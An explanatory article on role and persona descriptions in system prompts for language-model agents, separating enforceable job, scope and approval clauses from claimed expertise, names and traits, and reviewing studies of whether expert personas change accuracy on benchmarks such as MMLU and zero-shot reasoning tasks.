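# Role and persona descriptions for AI agents: what they change, what they do not, and how to test them

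## What a role description contains

A role description is text in which a developer tells a language model who or what to be while it works on a task. A short example is "You are a senior database engineer." Longer ones cover the job, the tools and the form of the answer, and some add a name or a temperament. Researchers were trying out role descriptions by 2021. Companies that sell language models still recommend them but now promise less from them than they once did.

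### The model, the prompt and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Companies train a model on large collections of documents, then on text formatted as conversations. After that, the model writes only the assistant's part in a conversation (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025).

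The system prompt is the text that a developer puts before the conversation to govern all of it. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) says it usually contains the model's role, its constraints and the format of its responses, while the user prompt contains the particular request. A tool is a program that the model can call for a specific purpose, such as searching files or querying a database. To call a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the program and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

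An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until the task is done. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives nearly the same definition and distinguishes agents from workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps. Willison (2025) recorded a shorter version that Anthropic's Hannah Moran gave at a workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop."

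The model receives the role description on every call. It retains nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software has to resend the system prompt, the task and the record of what the tools have returned so far. If an agent takes forty steps, the model processes its role description forty times. Valente therefore advises developers to keep the system prompt short.

Valente also built a small coding agent, Ark, with an 18-line loop and a 33-line system prompt. Only the prompt's first line, "You are a coding assistant", concerns who the model is. The rest sets out the response format, the tools and the rules for using them. The prompt started at 13 lines and grew as faults appeared. When the model produced changes to files it had never read, for instance, Valente added a rule that it must read a file before changing it. Valente did not test a grander job title, so Ark does not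 show what the opening line contributes.

### A database agent, clause by clause

The table below contains a complete role description for an agent that maintains a mail-order firm's customer database. The agent has two tools: `search_customers`, which finds records by name or address, and `run_sql`, which executes commands in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. The description runs down the left-hand column, and the other columns label each clause and give a way for software to enforce it.

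| Clause | Kind | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "You keep the customer database accurate: find duplicate, outdated and incomplete records and correct them." | Job | Send the agent only maintenance requests, and test the records after each run |
| "Work only in the tables *customers* and *addresses*." | Scope | Give the agent a database account with rights to those two tables |
| "Use `search_customers` to find records and `run_sql` to read or change them." | Permitted tools | Connect these two tools and no others |
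| "Finish with a JSON object containing *records_changed*, *reasons* and *open_questions*." | Output format | Reject any answer that lacks these fields |
| "Correct spelling and formatting on your own. Ask a person before you merge or delete records." | Decision rights | Hold every merge or deletion until a person approves it |
| "You are an expert database engineer with twenty years of experience." | Claimed expertise | None |
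| "Your name is Maria and you grew up in Lisbon." | Identity detail | None |
| "You are highly conscientious and never lose your patience." | Personality trait | None |

JSON is a structured text format that programs can read. The clauses from the job through the decision rights form the functional role, which some writers call a functional persona. The claim of expertise is an expert persona, the name and home town form an identity persona, and the conscientiousness and patience form a trait persona.

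Every part of the functional role concerns something outside the model that a program can check or block. In the benchmark of *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), no prompt names a tool, because the software fixes the permitted tools through a whitelist. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to remove the definition of the output format from the prompt where they can and to use a feature that validates the answer automatically. The job is the hardest of the five to enforce, because a program can count the remaining duplicates but cannot easily check whether the agent merged the right ones.

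A clause in a prompt is only a request. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) reports a real application whose prompt contained the rule "never write any query other than a select" (a select is the SQL command that reads data without changing it). A read-only database account enforces the same limit whether or not the model complies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that its own recommended wording for agents that handle payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and it tells developers to have a person approve each call to a tool that can move money. An agent that must never pay should get a tool that queues a payment for a person to release, and no tool that sends one.

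The functional clauses are still worth writing down. Without them, the database agent would learn about the approval rule only when it blocked an action, and no account setting can distinguish correcting a misspelt street from changing a customer's address. Decision rights also affect results when several agents share the work.

No setting can give the agent twenty years of experience. The expertise, identity and trait clauses only suggest a character, and their effect depends on what the model associates with that character. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) isolates this influence by comparing a neutral system prompt with three biographies, two of software engineers and one of a research librarian, on 12 coding tasks with two models. The biographies contain no instructions about format or quality, and the librarian's does not mention code. If the librarian's code differs, the cause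 must be an inference about how such a person would behave. A developer who wants the database agent to be conscientious can ask for this more directly by replacing the trait with a rule such as "Read the record again before you change it", and software can check the log to see whether the agent followed it.

Published counts of how often developers use roles don't make this distinction. Mao and colleagues used a language model to sort the contents of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications. They found a role or profile in 28.4% of them, an instruction stating the task in 86.7%, an output format in 39.7% and constraints in 35.7%. Where there was a role, it usually came first. But their category merges "profile", "capacity", "role" and "persona", so it includes both statements of a job, such as "You are a music recommendation system", and descriptions of character alone. *Who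 Controls the Conversation?* (2026) also groups who the AI is and what role it should play under one heading.

To find out what a role description does, a researcher compares it with a no-persona baseline, which is the same model on the same task without the role description. Deleting all eight clauses of the database example would remove the output format and the approval rule along with Maria from Lisbon, so the researcher couldn't tell which deletion mattered. A test of an agent's character clauses should therefore delete only those clauses. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which uses language models in place of the participants in human experiments, takes this approach. Its four system prompts have identical task instructions and differ only in the identity block, which ranges from nothing to a role with demographics and a life story.

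Any change of wording can shift a model's answers a little, whatever the words mean. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) therefore added a second control of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Their 162 personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in all seven models they tested.

### Three meanings of "role" and "persona"

The subject here is the character that a developer gives to an agent. Two other things are also called roles or personas, and search results mix all three.

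"Persona" can also mean the character of a user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research into work that assigns personas to models and work in which models adapt to the personas of the people they serve. The user may also be simulated. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 users, including experts and older adults, who each gave an agent a task in their own words. The agents' average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rephrased ones. The agents had no assigned character and never saw the users' profiles, so this drop is not evidence that giving an agent a persona harms its performance. The paper calls the simulated user the "persona agent", while OpenAI uses "agent persona" for the character of the agent.

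The other is the speaker label on a chat message. Software that talks to a model marks each message with a field called "role", which in OpenAI's scheme is set to system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The label records where a message came from and determines which instruction takes priority in a conflict. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text that a tool returns has no authority by default. Labels differ between suppliers. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages, so what most people call the system prompt is labelled "developer" there. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, therefore sends the same opening text as a system message to one family of models, Qwen, and as a developer message to another, gpt-oss. A role description is text inside a message and, apart from sharing the word "role", is unrelated to that message's label.

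### Why people expected roles to work

The expectation comes from how models learn. They train on text by many authors, and specialists write differently from people who are guessing. Inferring what kind of author is writing a document helps a model predict how it continues. If models do this, an opening that announces an expert might steer the model towards the way experts write, and perhaps towards what they know.

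*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the mechanism in a small experiment. Andreas generated 10,000 articles for an invented encyclopedia, each with a single author. The authors were of three types, in equal numbers. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles' text without author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. A phrase such as "You are an expert in biology" is an attempt to do with words what Andreas did by setting the state directly.

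Selecting an author does not add knowledge, though, as another of Andreas's examples shows. He gave a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model continued with the correct prediction that both fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The description changed the belief the model gave Pat, but the correct physics was available to the model in both cases.

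Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had put the idea to practical use a year earlier. They named a figure or situation that implies the qualities they wanted, such as a teacher talking to a student, instead of listing those qualities, and called this a "memetic proxy". In their one measured example, GPT-3 translated French into English after a prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator", and they scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On the larger of two models, the translator prompt scored 32.9 and the standard prompt without examples scored 18.7, but a bare layout with the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon, scored 33.3. On the smaller model, the translator prompt scored 26.5 and the bare layout 23.5. Most of the gain seems to have come from making the task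 clear, which is close to Reynolds and McDonell's own explanation that a good prompt locates a task the model has already learned.

The base GPT-3 model had learned only to continue text, so an unclear prompt left open who was writing. Current models are already trained to act as assistants, so a role description probably has less to specify. In later experiments, telling a model that it is an expert rarely made it more accurate, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the results of that research as mixed.

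### What the developers of the models advise

Anthropic's advice has changed the most. In 2024 the company wrote, in *Give Claude a role*, that a relevant role could "significantly improve" its model Claude's performance on complex mathematics and coding, and that there was rarely a reason not to try one. Its main example was a riddle that asks how many ducks there are if one has two ahead of it, one has two behind it and one is in the middle. Without a role, Claude answered five. With the role of "master logic bot", it answered that the number could be anything from three to five, which Anthropic presented as the better answer, although the usual solution is three.

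By November 2025 Anthropic was calling role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude". It promised "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis and financial modelling, and told developers to put the role in the system prompt and everything else in the user's message. In its main example, Claude reviews a software licence. The plain prompt yields a bland summary, while a prompt that begins "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company" yields a list of serious objections. But the second prompt also explains that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. Any of these three additions could have caused the difference, and the last two describe the task rather than the role.

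The current page, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and makes much more modest claims. Anthropic now writes that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that even one sentence makes a difference. The example given, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", is closer to a job description than a boast. The section on roles does not promise accuracy, though the same page does for worked examples, which suggests that the omission is deliberate.

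OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, though less neatly. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* reported that the company's early guide recommended giving the chatbot a role with the words "You are an expert …". For GPT-5.1, OpenAI recommended "a clear agent persona", this time to shape personality and style, especially in customer-facing agents. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* also includes a prompt that casts the model as an "autonomous senior pair-programmer" and immediately tells it to gather context, implement, test and keep going until the task is complete.

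The guidance for GPT-5.5 separates job from character most clearly. Its suggested prompt opens with one or two sentences on the model's "function, context, and job" and puts personality in a separate block. OpenAI adds that personality instructions should not replace clear goals, success criteria, tool rules or stopping conditions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* no longer has a section on roles. It gives advice on writing style, coding conventions, how far the model should carry a task and which decisions need the user's input. The last two are scope and decision rights, though the guide doesn't use those terms.

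OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a general guide that uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, still follows the older practice of telling developers to define the agent's role, and it includes a prompt that begins "You are a world class web developer". It also recommends opening with an "Identity" section that describes the assistant's purpose, communication style and high-level goals. Its sample describes a coding assistant that enforces a naming rule for variables in code for an old web browser. In the terms of the database example, the sample gives the assistant a job and a scope, but no named character like Maria.

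## Deciding whether to claim expertise: effects on factual accuracy

Telling a language model "You are an expert in X" does not make its answers to factual questions noticeably more accurate. In the most recent study, Kassis (2026, *Scientific Agents*) gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 4,488 questions from nine science tests. The model answered each question once with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and once with a one-sentence role that fitted the subject, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." The role raised the score on four tests and lowered it on five. No score changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and scores fell by about 0.2 points on average.

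One earlier study found expert personas harmless on most tasks, while another concluded that they reliably damage factual recall. This disagreement matters to developers who want an expert persona for some other reason, such as its effect on tone. Much of the evidence comes from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model that guesses should get about 25% right.

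### A search through 162 roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) looked for a role that would generally raise accuracy. They tested 162 roles, including "lawyer", "software engineer" and "mother", on 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects. The 2024 revision of the paper covers nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A mixed-effects regression estimated one effect for each role across all the models, while allowing each model its own general level of accuracy so that a strong model wouldn't make a role look good. No role was significantly more accurate than using no role. Most made no detectable difference, and a few lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did on Mistral-7B. On two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of the 162 roles had a detectable effect.

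Matching the role to the subject improved accuracy very little. A model told it was a lawyer did better on law questions than one told it was a doctor, but on average a role from the right field produced four more correct answers per thousand questions than a role from the wrong field.

The only large gain in accuracy came when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, which isn't possible in practice. At least part of that gain comes from choosing in hindsight, because a model that makes 162 attempts at a four-option question will often get it right at least once. They also tried to pick the role in advance, for example with a classifier trained to predict which roles would succeed. Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and on the Qwen model they did worse.

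### What a persona ought to do

Zheng and colleagues measured the effects of personas, while Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first asked what effects personas should have. They reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models and several lacked a baseline without a persona. Their experiment covers nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions. Fourteen of the tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The others test common misconceptions, mathematics and logic.

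They set three requirements. Write *M*(*p*, *T*) for the accuracy of a model with persona *p* on task *T*, and *M*(∅, *T*) for its accuracy with no persona. The expertise advantage is the difference between the two:

*Adv*(*p*, *T*) = *M*(*p*, *T*) − *M*(∅, *T*)

Luz de Araujo and colleagues say that a model given a persona with expertise in the task should perform at least as well as it does without one. They don't require a gain, since a good model should do its best without being told it is an expert.

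Robustness concerns details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name. It is the worst result in a set *I* of irrelevant personas:

*Rob*(*I*, *T*) = the minimum of *Adv*(*p*, *T*) over all *p* in *I*

This should be zero. The set contained either twelve names ("Your name is Fatima") or six favourite colours ("Your favorite color is green").

Fidelity concerns details that should matter, such as level of education. It compares the order in which the personas ought to perform with the order in which they did, using Kendall's tau:

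*Fid* = τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order and *D* is the number in the reverse order. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an expert in ancient history should do better than an expert in history, and an expert in Minoan civilisation should do better than both. If the Minoan expert does best but the history expert beats the ancient history expert, two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so tau is one third.

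#### Experts were mostly harmless

Some of the expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology." For others, a language model read each question and named a suitable expertise at three levels of detail, as in the Minoan example. The personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B with experts chosen for each question. Its accuracy never fell significantly, and with the middle level of detail it improved in 37% of tasks. The narrowest experts significantly reduced Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

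These percentages count every non-significant result as a success, so they could miss small losses. An average MMLU-Pro subject in the experiment has about 860 questions. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a real loss of two or three points could easily fail to reach significance. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a regression, which should have detected a general loss of several points. It found a slightly positive, non-significant effect for the fixed experts.

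The same regression found small but significant gains for the more specialised experts chosen separately for each question. Each step up in specialisation added 0.8 points of accuracy. To get these gains, a developer would need an extra model call before every question to decide which expert to name.

#### Names and colours sometimes did harm

The worst name or colour in a persona description significantly changed performance in 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, usually for the worse. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

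Taking the worst of many personas exaggerates the harm that a typical one does. If three names change a score by 0, −1 and −4 points, robustness is −4, although the average loss is 1.7. The minimum also falls as the list gets longer, even when the differences are pure noise. If names shifted a score at random with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of twelve would lower it by 1.6 points on average, though no name was really worse than another. The figure of almost 30 points comes from the extreme end of 4,374 combinations of model, task and name or colour, so it shows how large the loss can be but is a poor guide to the usual effect.

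Irrelevant personas do seem to do some harm. In the pooled regression, which predicts the gap to the baseline and not just the worst case, they had a significant negative effect. Yet in 3 to 14% of tasks, every irrelevant persona on the list beat the baseline. A favourite colour has no bearing on physics, so some models are probably reacting more to the presence of an extra sentence than to its meaning.

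#### Fidelity was patchy

The largest Llama and Gemma models did better with more educated personas in 51 to 88% of tasks, but the smaller models and the whole Qwen family mostly showed no clear order by education level. The persona's specialisation had no statistically significant effect in 74 to 88% of results. In many tasks, personas with expertise in the right field, a related field or an unrelated field performed about equally well, much as Zheng and colleagues had found.

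A model that faithfully adopts an "uneducated" persona gives worse answers. This fidelity is useful for simulating people, but not for an agent that has to get facts right.

#### Remedies for irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways of making models ignore irrelevant details. The first added rules to the persona, including one that attributes unrelated to the task should not affect reasoning or quality. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. The third combined the two.

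Across all nine models, these methods weakened the expertise advantage and did not improve robustness. On the two largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they brought robustness closer to zero, and expert personas still did no harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test why size mattered, but larger models may be better at working out what is irrelevant or rewriting a correct answer without making it wrong. Revision also reduced fidelity, probably because the first answer influenced the second.

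For most agents, deleting a persona detail is simpler than adding a rule to ignore it. In the earlier example, the developer can delete the database agent's name, Maria.

### The evidence for damage

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reported much worse results in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing, each in three lengths: minimal (a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician"), short (about 75 tokens) and long (about 150 tokens). Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the minimal version and 66.3% with the long one.

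Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, in which another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. They report that long expert personas raised scores in writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and extraction (pulling specified information out of a text) but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. On one safety benchmark, JailbreakBench, the model refused 70.9% of harmful requests when given a "safety monitor" persona, up from 53.2% without it.

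The paper concludes that personas help with what a model learns in its later training, such as tone, format and refusal, but harm its recall of facts from earlier training. The results are less consistent in the paper's fuller comparison of five models. Each cell in this table gives the result with no added persona, followed by the result with a persona matched to the category.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench average | Harmful requests refused (%) |
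|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

#### The losses on MMLU

Every model lost accuracy on MMLU, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. The largest losses look strange. For example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. This suggests a problem with how the model chose between the answer letters, not simply a loss of access to its knowledge.

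The persona in that case was a "helpful assistant", not a social scientist. Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for social science or for MMLU's "other" subjects, so they used the assistant persona for both. With it, the same Llama model scored 68.0% on the "other" subjects.

The stand-in also affects the result for Qwen2.5-7B. In the fuller comparison, the model's accuracy stayed at 68.3% on science questions with the science expert persona and at 63.6% on humanities questions with the humanities scholar persona. The whole loss came from the two groups of subjects where the persona claimed no expertise. This seems inconsistent with the paper's text, which reports losses in all four groups. On the other models, the real expert personas did lower the scores, by about 14 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

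The scoring method may explain more of the result than the personas do. Hu and colleagues put the persona before five worked examples and an MMLU question, then took whichever of the letters A to D was most probable as the next token, instead of letting the model write an answer. A persona that makes a model more likely to start with a sentence of explanation could change these probabilities without affecting its ability to answer correctly. Even without a persona, Llama's score fell by 4.4 points when Hu and colleagues emptied the default system prompt.

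#### The gains on MT-Bench and in refusals

MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so one answer can decide the result. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9 out of 10. With the mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. A drop of that size on one question lowers the category average by 0.75, more than any gain the paper highlights.

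The gains also vary from model to model. In the fuller comparison, a writing persona improved writing for only one of five models, Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain of 0.10 points was less than the stated uncertainty of about 0.5. Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories. Extraction improved by 1.65 points on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.73 on Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.20 points in extraction in this comparison, but the paper's text gives 0.65.

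The rise in refusals is the most consistent benefit, since it appears in all three models that refused anything to begin with. JailbreakBench contributed only 79 prompts, so the gain of 17.7 points amounts to 14 more refusals. The long persona also contains plain instructions, such as keeping "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". The bare label "You are a safety monitor" produced half the gain. None of the three refusal benchmarks measures whether the model started to refuse harmless requests.

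#### Reasoning-distilled models

The two R1 models in the table are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On MT-Bench, almost any persona improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the right field did no better than a random persona. Hu and colleagues point out that these three subjects dominated the training data. They suggest that any long opening text triggers the kind of reasoning the models learned.

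If so, the benefit comes from the extra text, not the expertise. The benefit did not extend to MMLU, where R1-Qwen-7B lost 18 points. The MT-Bench baselines were also uncertain, by more than a point for coding in both models.

#### PRISM, a gate for personas

Hu and colleagues developed PRISM, a method meant to keep the gains from personas without the losses. It teaches a model to behave as if it had a persona, but only on requests where the persona improves the answer. It requires only the model itself, the names of the domains and a template for writing personas.

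The model first generates questions for each of the twelve personas and answers each question with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona wins only if the model chooses its answer both times. This rule replaced a simpler method, grading answers one at a time. With that method, Mistral-7B favored the mathematician's answers in 68 of 100 cases, although an outside judge found that this persona lowered the mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. The persona's answers were longer and more elaborate, which seems to have hidden their errors.

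Next, Hu and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt. A small network, the gate, takes the model's internal state after its first layer as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The adapter is active if the number is 0.5 or higher. Otherwise, the original model answers without it.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate activated the adapter for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73 to 78% of the harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. With the adapter always on, MMLU accuracy fell to 67.4%, so the gate prevented a 4.3-point drop. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, however, the adapter barely lowered MMLU accuracy even without a gate. On the R1 models, the gate sent at least 97% of requests to the original model, which is close to not using personas at all.

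The gate is also only modestly accurate. It classified 68.8% of the 600 training examples correctly, compared with 53% for a rule of never using the persona. PRISM requires access to a model's weights, so developers can't use it with a closed model. They can still apply the underlying idea by using ordinary software to add a persona to only some requests.

### Does instruction following crowd out recall?

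Hu and colleagues suggest that the losses on MMLU may occur because a persona activates the model's "instruction-following mode" at the expense of recalling facts.

Some of their results are consistent with this. Longer personas reduced MMLU accuracy more. Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider the most optimised for system prompts, had the largest drop in accuracy and the largest rise in refusals, while Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, changed the least on both. But three models are very few for a trend, and the doubts about Llama's MMLU score also apply here.

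The explanation is also loose enough to fit almost any result, and Hu and colleagues seem to have sorted the MT-Bench categories after seeing which ones improved. They list zero-shot reasoning among the abilities that a model acquires in early training and that personas should therefore harm. But when reasoning scores rose on MT-Bench, they attributed the gain to better formatting, which a model learns in later training. They explain the gain in science the same way, although science questions surely require facts.

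A much longer prompt is a better test of whether instructions crowd out recall, because if they do, it should seriously reduce accuracy. Besides the one-sentence roles, Kassis tested professional profiles that describe how a specialist works, which tools to use and what mistakes to avoid. These typically run to about 4,800 tokens, some thirty times the length of Hu and colleagues' long personas. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.2. The largest loss was 2.2 points on a medical test, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A profile from an unrelated profession, such as a radiologist's for a molecular biology question, did about as well as the right one.

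This shows that the explanation doesn't hold in general, but it doesn't quite rule out the mechanism, because Gemini 3.8 Flash reasons before it answers and may recover a fact that it might miss in an immediate reply. Kassis tried to minimize this reasoning, but the model still reasoned on most questions. Hu and colleagues took the answer from the very next token, which left no chance to recover a missed fact.

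Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied the internal activity of small models as they answered MMLU questions. They changed one word in the prompt, such as from "good student" to "bad student", and collected questions that the model got right with only one of the two words. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one to see which parts restored the right answer. In their main model, which has one billion parameters, the early layers turned the word into a richer representation, which the middle layers used to choose an answer. Swapping words with similar meanings, such as "good" and "sharp", had less effect.

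So a persona's meaning can affect which answer the model chooses, which a general shift into an instruction-following mode would not necessarily cause. But the effect was tiny. The probability of the correct letter was 0.27 percentage points lower with negative student descriptions than with positive ones. Poonia and Jain did not test whether following instructions competes with recall, and nobody else seems to have tested this directly.

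### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies differ in their models, the length of the persona and the test.

| Study | Models | Claim of expertise | Test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, 3 to 72 billion parameters | One short sentence | 2,410 MMLU questions | No role reliably better than none; a few worse |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | One short sentence | 27 tasks, written answers | No significant loss in 78 to 100% of tasks |
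| Hu and colleagues | Five open-weight models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | About 5 to 150 tokens | MMLU, probability of each letter | Losses of 1.4 to 22.1 points |
| Kassis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | One sentence, or about 4,800 tokens | Nine science tests, written answers | Average losses of 0.2 and 0.6 points |

Hu and colleagues' models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but size and age alone do not seem to explain the damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found no general harm. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, as Hu and colleagues did, and none of their 162 roles affected its performance.

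Length explains only part of the difference. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, the long persona lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, but the minimal one still lowered it by 3.6, and "You are a STEM expert" is no longer than the sentences that did not reduce accuracy in the other studies.

The most likely remaining cause is the testing method. Only Hu and colleagues placed a persona before five worked examples and read the answer from the probabilities of the letters. Rerunning their personas with written answers could settle the question. Until then, the reliable damage they found seems better explained by their scoring method than by expert personas in general, and "usually harmless" is the better guide for an agent that writes its answers.

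None of these tests covers open-ended questions, where a role might help a model choose what to include. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on 1,140 such questions and used another language model to grade the answers. Accuracy averaged 4.054 out of 5 without a role and 4.052 with a generic expert role, although the style of the answers changed.

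Telling the database agent "You are an expert database engineer with twenty years of experience" is unlikely to make its statements about databases more accurate, but the line is cheap enough to keep if the developer likes its effect on style. In Kassis's tests of written answers, however, long professional profiles made each successful call 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive, partly because the model produced more text.

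The full profiles had one apparent advantage, which could mislead anyone running a similar comparison. On the largest of the nine tests, 27.9% of calls with the short baseline prompt failed for technical reasons at the first attempt, compared with 1.2% of calls with a full profile. If Kassis had counted these failures as wrong answers, the full profile would have scored 71.6% and the baseline 54.0%. A profile from the wrong profession would have scored 71.9%. After Kassis repeated the failed calls, the full profile's lead over the baseline was 0.8 points.

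## When a persona helps or harms step-by-step reasoning

A persona can greatly raise a model's score on multi-step problems if it gets the model to write out steps it would otherwise skip. When the model writes out its steps anyway, a suitable job title usually changes the score by a few points, up or down. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so these models probably won't repeat the largest gains from the early experiments.

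The experiments mostly test zero-shot reasoning, in which a model solves a multi-step problem without worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call the steps the model writes out a chain of thought.

### An early success

The best-known positive result is from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The method adds a short conversation before the question. The researcher assigns a role, such as "you are an excellent math teacher", and the model replies in character. Kong and colleagues sampled several replies, kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role, and put that same exchange before every question in a dataset, so each question needs only one call to the model.

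The tests used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and twelve datasets. Six datasets contain arithmetic word problems, and two contain common-sense questions. The other four contain puzzles: joining the last letters of four words, tracking whether a coin is heads up, calculating dates, and tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. Giving the model a role raised accuracy on ten datasets and made almost no difference on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. Average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 80.6%.

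About four-fifths of the total gain came from three puzzles on which GPT-3.5 did not write out its working without being asked. The table compares the role with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which asks for working directly. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | No persona | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
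| Object Tracking | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| Average of the other nine | 77.5 | 76.5 | 80.7 |

One Last Letter question asked the model to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian". Without a role, the model answered "saznln". With the teacher role, it listed each word with its last letter and correctly answered "sann". Kong and colleagues conclude that the role implicitly triggers a chain of thought, and that it can produce a better chain than directly asking for one does. The first claim fits the results well. The second rests on Last Letter and on the other nine datasets, where most of the gain came from two sets of arithmetic problems, AQuA (up 10.3 points) and SVAMP (up 8.5).

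Expertise explains little of the gain on SVAMP. The model scored 75.3% with no persona, 83.8% as the maths teacher, 82.3% as a police officer and 82.2% as a farmer. On AQuA, the maths teacher scored four points higher than the farmer, a difference of about ten questions. Only a careless student and a "math rookie" scored below the no-persona baseline on both datasets, and their descriptions told the model that it always made mistakes.

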